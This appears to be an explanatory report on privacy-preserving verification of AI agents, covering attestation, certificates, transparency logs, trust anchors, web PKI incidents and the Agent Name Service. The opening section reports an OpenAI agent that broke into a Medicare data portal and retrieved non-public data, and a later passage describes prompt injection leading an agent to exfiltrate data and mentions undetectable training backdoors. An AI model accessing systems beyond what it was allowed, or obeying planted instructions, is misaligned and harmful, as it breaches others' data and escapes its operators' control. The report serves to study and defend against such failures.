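# Privacy-Preserving, Open-Source Verification of AI Agents with Federated or Distributed Trust Anchors

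## What outsiders can check about an AI agent, and whom they must trust

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions for someone, such as calling other programs, filling in forms, making payments, or writing and running code. The person or organisation that runs it is its operator. Most people who deal with an agent have no access to the operator's machines, and the operator usually has good reasons not to grant it. Verification techniques let such an outsider, called a verifier, check a claim about an agent without seeing the code, model or data behind it. Many of these techniques predate AI agents and come from web security, chip making and cryptocurrency. They all ultimately depend on a key or authority that the verifier accepts without further proof, usually called a trust anchor.

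### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government heard about it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then got into the Medicare statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed an address for public security tips at Services Australia,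 the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there noticed the email the following afternoon.

According to OpenAI's account in the email, the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file, and the company had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or credentials. Services Australia could test its own server, and by 15 September its staff had confirmed the vulnerability. But only OpenAI's records could show which model had been at work, what instructions it had, and whether the company's review had missed anything. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word about those measures too.

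Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the incident's direct implications were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

A law of that kind compels disclosure, and technical verification tries to make part of that disclosure checkable. Verification would have been of limited use in this case because the agent came in through a public interface that required no account or password, and nothing obliged it to carry credentials. The techniques help when an operator wants outsiders to believe its claims about an agent, or when the party the agent contacts rejects agents that can't prove anything about themselves.

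### Four claims that are easy to run together

A verifier may want to know who runs an agent, what software ran, what the agent did, or whether it followed a stated rule. These are separate claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that every current mechanism authenticates a container for the agent's identity, such as a token or a certificate, but never the model weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the intent behind the next action. One of their examples is the "Agent Card" in Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for agents that deal with each other. The card is a file listing the agent's name, address and skills, which the operator publishes and may sign. A signature ties the file to its publisher, but no third party has confirmed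 that the model at that address is the one described. Identification is often weaker still in practice. In a 2026 industry survey that they cite, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys, which makes it hard even for the operator to tell which agent did what.

Knowing exactly which software an agent ran is not enough to establish what it did. The same weights can give different outputs for the same input, and an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it reads while working. Outsiders also need a record made at the time and some reason to believe it is complete. Engineers can build logs that reveal later edits, but those logs cannot reveal actions that the logging software never recorded.

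A complete record can show that the agent obeyed a rule only if somebody has stated the rule precisely enough to test. A program can check "no payment above $500 without approval" against a list of payments, but it has no comparable way to check "act in the customer's interest". Some designs check actions before they happen, using a gate between the agent and its tools that compares each proposed action with a written policy and blocks the ones that break it. The four claims do not have to come in order. Without revealing its name or the payments, an operator could in principle prove that its agent kept to a spending limit.

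Even if all four claims check out, the agent's judgement may still be bad. The clearest case is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document it reads. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout, the hardware confirms that the right code is running, and a cryptographic proof that the agent had permission to open the database is valid even while the agent copies the data out for somebody else. A written rule catches this only if it forbids that particular action. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about models in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Knowing which model ran does not establish that the model is trustworthy, and even someone with the weights has no generally effective way to detect a backdoor introduced during training.

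The checks are still useful. Allen and colleagues also argue that guardrails inside the model will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that verified execution provides assurances these guardrails cannot. Verification removes several ways of being deceived about an agent, but testing and supervision are needed to judge whether it does its job well and can safely be left to work alone.

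### What each side wants to keep private

Operators usually want to keep a model's weights private because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. They also want to protect system prompts and the code around the model, which may contain business methods or help an attacker find a way in. Customer data are often protected by law, and customers care about their privacy regardless.

Checking can protect these secrets as well as threaten them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of how one machine proves its state to another. It describes a manufacturer that ships its model encrypted and releases the decryption key only after the receiving device has proved that it runs a suitable protected environment. The same kind of proof helps customers. An encrypted connection does not keep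 a medical question private if the program at the other end forwards the question to an insurer, so customers need to know what that program is.

The evidence can leak information too. It may show that a machine runs an outdated software version with known weaknesses, which helps an attacker choose targets. One remedy, Direct Anonymous Attestation, lets a device prove that it belongs to a large set of genuine devices without revealing which one it is.

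Verification can expose whom the verifier is checking. A shop that asks an authority about every visiting agent gives that authority a list of its visitors. Cryptography can conceal what is in a credential, but Otsuka and colleagues note that it does not hide that a check took place, when it happened, or who asked for it. Across a large organisation, these events together reveal what its agents do all day. They see no current framework that resolves the conflict between an investigator's need to link events and the privacy requirement that nobody be able to link them.

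### Hashes, signatures, certificates and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns data of any length, whether a sentence or a terabyte of weights, into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If an operator publishes the hash of its model today, anyone who later obtains the hash of the running model can tell whether the operator has swapped the model. The weights stay secret because recovering them from the hash is infeasible. Short secrets, such as a system prompt, are less safe, because someone who suspects that the prompt is one of a thousand likely texts can hash them all and compare. Careful operators therefore add a random value to the text before hashing it.

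Hashes also make logs tamper-evident. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. An operator who holds the only copy could still alter an entry and recompute every later hash. Outsiders must therefore have saved a recent hash or rely on a transparency log, a public append-only record designed so that others can detect changes to its history.

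A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs data with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this data. It does not identify the holder or show that the signed statement is true.

A verifier checks an operator's identity through a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. To check the certificate, the verifier needs the key of the authority that signed it. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, and the verifier follows the chain upwards until it reaches a key already in its own store of trust anchors. In the definition that Birkholz and colleagues use, a trust anchor is a public key together with data that limit what the key is authoritative about. For example, a chip maker's key should be trusted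 only for claims about that maker's chips.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind verifier has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The verifier shows them to the prover, hides them, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see the colours always answers correctly, while one who is guessing has an even chance in each round and about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2^20) of answering correctly twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the verifier has very strong evidence that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

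Modern systems replace the conversation with a single short proof. For an AI model, as Allen and colleagues describe it, the operator first publishes a commitment to the weights θ, such as a hash. Then, for an input *x* and an output *y*, the operator proves that *y* = *f*(*x*, θ) for the committed weights, without revealing θ to the verifier. Generating these proofs is slow. They cite a benchmark from the company Modulus Labs in which a proof took about a minute for networks of about 18 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Protected hardware is a much faster option where verifiers are willing to trust it. Running an 8-billion-parameter model inside such hardware slowed the model by less than 7%.

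### Remote attestation, step by step

The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that shields running code and data from the machine's other software, including its operating system. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about which software is running inside the TEE. Products differ in detail, but the general procedure is as follows.

1. During manufacture the chip generates or receives a private signing key. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier already holds the maker's own key as a trust anchor.
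2. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, and that core can go on to hash the application. These hashes are the measurement.
3. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, an unpredictable number known as a nonce.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce and sends back the result.
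5. The verifier follows the certificate chain to the maker's key, checks the signature, confirms that its own nonce came back, and compares the measurement with an expected value.

Without the nonce, an operator could save one genuine reply and replay it for years while running something else. But the nonce shows only that the hardware signed the reply after the challenge was sent. The measurement may date from when the machine started, and the machine's state can change a moment after the reply. An agent compromised by a prompt injection after the measurement still produces the correct hash.

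The procedure also requires outsiders to trust several parties. An attacker who obtains the keys at the factory can forge replies. Allen and colleagues add that the protocol would not stop a chip maker working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake environment. They also note that current server TEEs are not designed to resist someone with physical access, so outsiders must trust the company housing the machine. Accidental flaws can also undermine attestation, as when a processor flaw known as ÆPIC Leak allowed attackers to extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone.

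Many outsiders will never carry out step 5 themselves. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a checking service, receives a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. In their background-check model, the outsider receives the raw evidence and passes it to the service. Both models save the outsider a lot of work, because the outsider needs only the service's key instead of keys from many manufacturers. But the service's key is a new trust anchor, and whoever controls it can approve a machine that should fail.

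### What open source adds

A verification tool with published source code is better than having the operator run all these checks on its own website and display a green tick, because outsiders can run the tool on their own computers and read what it does. They can see whether it compares the nonce, which trust anchors it has built in, and where its expected values come from. A second team can write an independent version and see whether the two agree.

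None of this makes the operator's servers open to inspection. Even a flawless, fully public tool may report only that the measurement matches the expected value. If the operator supplied that value and keeps the agent's code secret, a match shows only that the operator is running what it said it would run, though the check would still reveal an unannounced change of software. To learn more, the verifier needs somebody trustworthy to have examined the software behind the hash. Publishing the server code helps only when outsiders can connect it with the measurement, typically through a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same program. Even then, the evidence covers only what runs inside the measured environment, not the operator's other machines or any copies of the data that reach them.

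### One authority among many, or many acting together

Systems with more than one authority come in two forms, both often called "decentralised". In federated trust, several independent authorities follow shared rules, and each can vouch alone. Distributed trust splits one power among *n* parties, so that at least *m* of them must act together to use it. This minimum is the quorum, written *m*-of-*n*. A common method is threshold signing, which splits a private key into shares so that signing requires a quorum of shareholders and no single party ever has the whole key.

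Federated and distributed trust anchors fail in opposite ways. In a federation, a verifier accepts statements from any of *n* authorities, so a single dishonest or hacked authority can deceive it. For illustration, if each of fifty authorities has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99^50, or roughly 39%. Adding authorities makes a federation more open and harder to shut down, but also easier to fool. Under a distributed *m*-of-*n* rule, a false statement gets through only if at least *m* parties fail or collude. But legitimate statements also need *m* signatures, so they are blocked when fewer than *m* signers are available.

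Verifiers can partly choose whom they trust. A verifier that accepts three authorities instead of fifty has fewer to trust, and one that requires statements from two separate authorities has in effect set up its own quorum. Birkholz and colleagues mention a narrower option, in which the verifier stores the keys of particular devices instead of accepting everything from a given manufacturer.

Either arrangement depends on the authorities actually being independent. Five key holders who all work for one company, or who all install the same faulty update, provide much less protection than five independent ones. The label "decentralised" is a poor guide to independence. Otsuka and colleagues observe that decentralised identifiers still rely on registries, trust frameworks and revocation lists that need coordinating authorities.

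### Four questions for any system

A scheme with "verified" in its name may prove only that someone controls a web address, or that a certain program was running at the time of the check.

Hardware that hides a customer's prompt from the operator may still let the operator see when the customer connected, and a checking service may see every enquiry.

The key holders include the chip maker, the checking service and whoever publishes the expected values, as well as the authority named on the certificate.

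Revocation permanently withdraws a key, certificate, credential or registration before it expires, while suspension can be reversed. Whoever holds either power can cut off a compromised agent, but can also misuse it to cut off an agent they find inconvenient. Services that accept the agent's credentials also need to learn that they have been withdrawn. Otsuka and colleagues describe agents whose access tokens stay valid long after the reasons for issuing them have lapsed, at services that typically have no direct channel back to the issuer. Newer protocols notify those services as soon as the issuer withdraws access, but only if the services have subscribed.

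## Web certificates: how browsers decide which authorities count

When a browser opens an https address, it checks the site's certificate. The system behind these certificates dates from the 1990s and is the longest-running large federation of trust anchors. Several schemes for identifying AI agents build on it. Its failures are unusually well documented because browser makers argue about many of them on public mailing lists.

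A site owner gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company or public body that checks whether the applicant controls a domain name such as example.com. Typically the authority issues a random value, the applicant publishes it on the site or in the domain's records, and the authority looks for it there. It then signs a certificate that ties the name to the applicant's public key. All this establishes is control of a name, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can pass the check quite honestly. (The domain's records have a separate protection, a chain of signatures that starts from a single DNS root key, but many owners have never switched it on.)

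### Who picks the authorities

Each browser relies on a root store, a list of the authorities' keys that it accepts as trust anchors. Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each run a root programme to decide which authorities to include. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who blogs at Educated Guesswork, explains that in practice an authority needs all four to accept it, since few site owners would want a certificate that fails for some of their visitors. Once accepted, an authority can vouch for a site without any other authority's agreement.

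Authorities and browser makers negotiate common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. Browser makers can also add their own rules. Google's *Moving Forward Together* explains that some changes may appear only in Chrome's policy, and Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* says an authority that breaks that policy risks limits on its certificates or removal.

One such change that matters for agents came in February 2025, when Chrome's policy began to require that root keys in its store be used only to authenticate websites, with a deadline of June 2026. This rules out using those keys for client certificates, which a visitor presents to a site, as an agent might when it calls another company's service. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* reported that the authorities DigiCert and Sectigo had stopped issuing client certificates months before the deadline.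 Chrome's policy had therefore changed what they sold to all customers, including those whose software had nothing to do with Chrome.

### The DigiNotar break-in

In 2011 an intruder used a Dutch certificate authority, DigiNotar, to impersonate Google to people in Iran. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the protected part of its network on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed it had contained the problem. It did not immediately tell its customers or the government, which is the first criticism in *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

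On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attack worked regardless of which authority Google itself used, because a browser that accepts an authority accepts its certificates for every domain.

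Every certificate from the affected authorities had to be rejected, including the genuine ones, because nobody could establish what the intruder had done. All eight servers that issued certificates were compromised, and the logs stored on them showed signs of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The software may also have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. DigiNotar, which went bankrupt, had also supplied the Dutch state, and IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the disruption to public services.

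### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's records were useless as evidence because the intruder could edit them. Certificate Transparency, which engineers developed in response to the attack, records each certificate in public logs that other organisations run. These logs give a domain's owner a chance to discover a false certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

The logs store certificates in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into one hash. Take a log with four certificates, *d1* to *d4*, and a hash function *H* whose output is 32 bytes long:

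- Hash each certificate: *h1* = *H*(*d1*), *h2* = *H*(*d2*), *h3* = *H*(*d3*), *h4* = *H*(*d4*).
- Hash the results in pairs: *h12* = *H*(*h1*, *h2*) and *h34* = *H*(*h3*, *h4*).
- Hash the pair that remains: *R4* = *H*(*h12*, *h34*). This is the root.

A change to any certificate therefore changes the root. (Real logs also put one marker byte in front of a certificate and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

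An inclusion proof lets a verifier confirm that a certificate is in the tree without downloading the rest of the tree. For example, if the verifier has the certificate *d3* and the root *R4*, the log supplies two hashes, *h4* and *h12*. The verifier computes *h3* from the certificate, combines it with *h4* to get *h34*, combines *h12* with *h34*, and compares the result with *R4*. If the log had left *d3* out, its operator would need to find other values that hash to the same root to pass this check, which is infeasible.

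The proof contains one hash per level, and each new level doubles the capacity of the tree. Thirty levels hold 2^30 entries, about 1.07 billion. A proof for a log with a billion certificates therefore needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since the verifier last looked. Suppose the verifier saved the root when the log had three certificates, *R3* = *H*(*h12*, *h3*), and now sees *R4*. The log supplies *h12*, *h3* and *h4*. The verifier rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root, *H*(*h12*, *H*(*h3*, *h4*)), from all three, then checks that they match *R3* and *R4*. If the operator had replaced *d1* after the verifier saved *R3*, *h12* would have changed, and no single value of it could produce both roots.

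The log operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, commits the operator to one version of the log's whole history.

Site owners want a working certificate immediately, so the log first returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, typically within a day. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs logs itself, reports in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who holds a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot produce one, the signed timestamp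 is evidence that the promise was broken.

### Logs that show two histories

A dishonest operator could get around all of this by keeping two trees. The operator would add a false certificate for a bank to one tree, show that tree only to the people under attack, and show the bank a tree without the certificate. Because each tree grows properly and every proof is valid, the victims' software would find the certificate where it expects to, while the bank would have no sign of it.

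To catch the operator, the two sides have to compare what it sent them. The IETF specification relies on comparing tree roots and consistency proofs. If two signed heads give the same number of entries but different roots, the two signatures together prove the operator's misconduct. If the sizes differ, the operator has to supply a consistency proof between them, which it can't do if the histories diverge. But a browser under attack may have no safe channel for making these comparisons.

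Witnesses do the comparison in advance. A witness is an independent server that stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the log produces a new head, the witness requests a consistency proof and co-signs only if the new tree extends the old one. The user's software accepts a head only if a quorum of witnesses, say 7 of 10, has co-signed it.

An operator needs *m* signatures on each of two conflicting histories, or 2*m* in total, to create a split. An honest witness signs only one history, but a dishonest one can sign both. With *f* dishonest witnesses among *n*, the operator can collect at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f* signatures, so a split is possible only if *f* is at least 2*m* − *n*. If the quorum is 7 of 10, a split takes four dishonest witnesses. If it is 5 of 10, a split takes none, because the operator can show one history to five honest witnesses and the other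 to the remaining five. A quorum therefore protects against a split only if it exceeds half the witnesses.

Browsers currently rely mainly on the two timestamps for ordinary certificates, on the theory that two log operators are unlikely to conspire with the same attacker. They do not require witnesses, but this may change with Merkle Tree Certificates. In this design, an authority signs one tree head for a large batch of certificates, other parties can co-sign it, and each site sends an inclusion proof. Google plans to invite established log operators to help start the public system in early 2027, and to finalise the entry rules for further authorities early in that phase.

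### What the logs disclose

A public log publishes every name in every certificate, so naming a server after an unannounced product or an internal system can reveal it. An owner can avoid this with a wildcard certificate, which covers every name under a domain without listing them, but then the servers typically have to share one key or use several certificates for the same broad name. Agent registries that borrow the log design, such as the Agent Name Service, have the same problem.

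A browser that fetched an inclusion proof for each site would also reveal to the log operator which sites its user visited. This is one reason browsers accept the signed timestamps instead.

Public logs exposed internal tests at Fina, a Croatian financial agency that is also a certificate authority. Its staff had signed the test certificates with its real signing key, and the certificates named a made-up company, TEST D.D., and domains like testssl.finatest.hr. They also contained the address 1.1.1.1, which belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up domain names.

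### Twelve certificates that nobody read

Cloudflare found that Fina had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Anyone who had one of these certificates and its private key, and could intercept traffic, could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Cloudflare has seen no sign that anybody did. Fina said it had kept the private keys in its own environment and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

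The entries had been in the logs for a year and a half when a post on the forum Hacker News mentioned them on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare's reporting programme misfiled two warnings. The company finally reacted when Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report*, a message on a public mailing list, that three of the certificates were still valid.

Cloudflare was about as well placed as any organisation to notice, since it runs logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. But its monitor did not alert on certificates for numerical addresses. Its filters were also too crude for the number of certificates it handles, and the company had not turned on alerts for all its own domains because of the resulting noise. Cloudflare was also lucky that the log entries existed. Unlike browsers, most programs that look up domain names do not require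 logging, so Fina's certificates would have worked with them even if Fina had not logged them.

The damage was limited mainly because few root stores accepted Fina. Microsoft's root store and an EU trust list did, but the root stores of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not.

### Removing an authority: Symantec and Entrust

Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because it was small, but Symantec was too large to drop that quickly. In January 2015, Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones, and in Firefox they accounted for 42% of certificate checks, though Google thought the second figure greatly overstated the likely disruption.

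*Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces Google's messages on the case. An investigation began in January 2017 with 127 suspect certificates and by March covered at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates through its systems without proper supervision, and according to Google it was slow to disclose what it knew. Google objected that it could no longer rely on Symantec's word that a check had taken place. It did not allege that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

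Google first proposed lowering the maximum age of the Symantec certificates Chrome would accept with each release. After months of public argument, it settled on two dates, set out in *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). In April 2018 Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging all its certificates. In October 2018 it would reject nearly all the rest. Symantec meanwhile agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, in a deal worth $950 million according to PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act*.

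Many customers had not replaced their Symantec certificates despite well over a year's notice and free replacements from DigiCert. In October 2018 Mozilla announced in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* that it would put off the last step in Firefox because more than 1% of the top million sites had not switched. The Register (2018) thought that figure was high and cited researcher Scott Helme's count of 1,139 sites, about a tenth as many. On either count, Mozilla left users exposed to a known risk for longer because ending trust in Symantec's certificates would have broken sites they visited, so an authority's size helps protect it from removal.

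Google handled Entrust more quickly. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, again without alleging a break-in. Hours earlier, Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described persistent problems since 2020. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), Entrust's chief executive called Google's decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led to it.

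This time existing certificates kept working until they expired, and Chrome rejected only those issued from 12 November 2024. Certificate Transparency made this possible. An authority can backdate a certificate, so Chrome used the log operators' timestamps instead of the date on the certificate. Apple's cut-off came a few days later and Mozilla's at the end of the month, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*. Entrust's customers had to find another authority at their next renewal, or use certificates from SSL.com, which formed a partnership with Entrust, as Cloudflare reported. Companies that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could override the decision by adding Entrust's root key to their own machines.

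### Why revocation works poorly

Browsers remove an authority for systematic failures. When one key is stolen or one certificate is issued by mistake, the authority is supposed to revoke the affected certificate, and browsers have to find out. Originally, authorities published lists of revoked certificates, but these grew large and were often out of date by the time a browser read them. A later method lets the browser ask the authority about each certificate it encounters, which slows the connection and reveals to the authority which sites a person visits. Fox-IT's figure of 298,140 addresses came from such requests, which victims' browsers had sent to DigiNotar's server to check the false Google certificate.

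Browsers also generally connected anyway if the live check got no answer, because authorities' servers sometimes fail. This made the check weak against attackers, since someone who can intercept a connection to Google can usually block the browser's request to the authority too.

Browser and operating-system makers therefore distribute their own block lists. In the Fina case, about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Cloudflare still advised companies to check their own machines, because revocation does not reach every device immediately.

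The alternative is to let certificates expire sooner. In 2017 Google proposed a nine-month limit for Symantec's certificates. It argued that a false certificate could then do harm for nine months at most, and that if Google later had to remove Symantec altogether, all of Symantec's customers would have moved within the same period. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten certificate lifetimes on a schedule that applies to every publicly trusted authority.

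| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse a check of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Renewing by hand every six weeks is impractical for most organisations, so the schedule in effect forces them to automate. Shorter lifetimes also make revocation less important, but it is still necessary. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011, when DigiNotar's first false certificate was issued, would have worked until 26 August, well into the attack in Iran. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, already offers certificates that last about six days, which come closer to replacing revocation, but a site that uses them depends on its authority being available every week.

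### Article 45 and the limits on browsers

Four American organisations have power over who may vouch for websites, which has long annoyed European certificate providers and some governments. The EU's revised eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity and signatures, challenges that power. Member states approve certain providers to issue "qualified" website certificates, which name the company or person behind a site. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the name.

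The European Signature Dialog (ESD, 2023) supported the text during the final negotiations. It argued that users should be able to see who owns a site and that browser makers should not be able to decide these matters unilaterally. The first point addresses a gap, since an ordinary certificate for a misspelt bank address looks as good as the bank's own.

Opponents thought Article 45 could lead to a repeat of DigiNotar, with the law protecting the authority at fault. The campaign page *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?*, from Last Chance for eIDAS, argued that any authority a browser accepts can issue a certificate for any site, so a malicious one approved by a state could read the traffic of everyone using that browser. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) called the draft ambiguous and noted that browsers' requirements are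 in some respects stricter than the article's. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025), a study of the controversy, records that some supporters of the article dismissed such arguments as disinformation.

The European Union adopted the final text in April 2024, and it entered into force that May. Article 45a forbids browser makers to take measures contrary to the duty of recognition, except that they may act against an identified certificate or set of certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. A browser maker that does so must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the provider and the certificate's holder in writing. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it must ask the browser maker to end the measure.

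Read alone, this would make a removal like Entrust's very hard, because Google's case against Entrust rested on years of poor compliance rather than a breach. But recital 65, in the law's explanatory preamble, limits recognition to the link between a site and its owner's identity. It leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections and authenticate domains. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but don't themselves create duties, so critics had reason to want more than a recital.

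The EU's technical rules now give browsers much of the freedom to apply their own security policies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) restates that freedom and names the standard for qualified certificates in browsers. The regulation applies from 6 January 2027. Under the standard, ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI); Policy and security requirements* (2025), the browser first evaluates the site's connection certificate under its own security policy. If the certificate fails, the procedure ends, and the browser may warn the user and must not show the EU mark. If it passes, the browser then checks the EU's list and displays the owner's name. A site can also keep an ordinary certificate for the connection and use the qualified one only to sign a statement that the two certificates belong together.

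If browsers follow this order, a state-approved authority that they distrust cannot use its qualified status to intercept traffic. It could still attach a false company name to a site, and Article 45a would restrict how browsers respond. Fina's example shows that the worry about weak authorities on official lists is reasonable. Mozilla opposed the draft but has since built support for qualified certificates, which Firefox 153 verifies and displays by default on desktop computers (keeler, *enable QWACs by default on desktop*).

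## The Agent Name Service: agent identity tied to domain names

The Agent Name Service (ANS) applies web certificates and transparency logs to AI agents. An operator that controls example.com can register an agent as ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com, a name that combines a software version with a host in that domain. Anyone who deals with the agent can check that it holds a key registered under that name and that nobody has revoked the registration.

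### From a paper to a Linux Foundation project

The idea comes from *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, a 2025 paper by Vineeth Sai Narajala of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and three co-authors. The paper proposed a registry that would work with any of the competing protocols agents use to communicate. The registry would use certificates to identify agents and give them names modelled on internet domain names.

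GoDaddy, which sells domain names, turned the proposal into a service. The company called it the "internet's first trust layer for AI agents", according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*. *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS* (Rudra, 2026) reports that GoDaddy ran the service on its existing certificate and domain systems for months before the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, became involved. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 23 June that it intended to take on the project, and did so on 10 November.

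Meanwhile, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) had cut the name from six parts to three and added a second certificate and a transparency log. Courtney and colleagues submitted this version to the Internet Engineering Task Force as individuals, so it had no official standing, and it expired on 15 October 2026. In practice, the project's own specification has replaced it, in seven documents numbered ANS-0 to ANS-6.

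The Linux Foundation calls the new specification "formalized". The project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still calls the documents drafts under active development. They carry version numbers of 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), and on 19 November a GoDaddy employee's proposal to mark them "Active" was still awaiting approval. (Le Fil IA's article is an AI-written summary of a French trade report, so its finer details need some caution.)

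### Registering an agent

Courtney and colleagues use the example of a customer support agent, version 1.5.0, at support.example.com. Its registration goes roughly like this:

1. The operator sends the registration authority the host name, the version number, a display name, at least one address where the agent accepts connections, and a request for an identity certificate. The operator creates the private keys itself and never sends them.
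2. The registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain, using the same kind of random-value challenge that certificate authorities use for websites.
3. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary web certificate for support.example.com, unless the operator already has one. A private certificate authority issues the identity certificate, which covers the full name, including the version.
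4. The registration authority signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log. After this step nobody can alter the record, and any correction needs a new entry.
5. The operator receives the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which it publishes under its domain. One record tells other agents where to connect, another links to the log entry, and a third holds the hash of the web certificate.

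The draft is inconsistent about the order of the last two steps. This sequence puts the log entry before the DNS records, but under the draft's list of registration states, an agent on an outside domain becomes active only after a check of its DNS records. The sample log entry also lists the records as already in place. An authority that followed the sequence could permanently log DNS records that the operator never published.

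The design needs a private certificate authority because the CA/Browser Forum's rules prohibit public ones from putting names that start with ans:// into web certificates. A private authority is also not subject to the forum's limits on certificate lifetimes or to Chrome's ban on using its trusted root keys for client certificates. That ban would otherwise be a serious obstacle, because agents use their identity certificates as client certificates. When one registered agent calls another, the caller presents its identity certificate, which shows its name and version, and the agent receiving the call presents its web certificate, which shows its host name.

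But no browser or operating system includes the private authority's root key. Every verifier has to install it, usually through the project's software tools, and so accepts a trust anchor that no browser maker supervises. According to Le Fil IA, the newer documents make the identity certificate optional.

### Nobody measures the software

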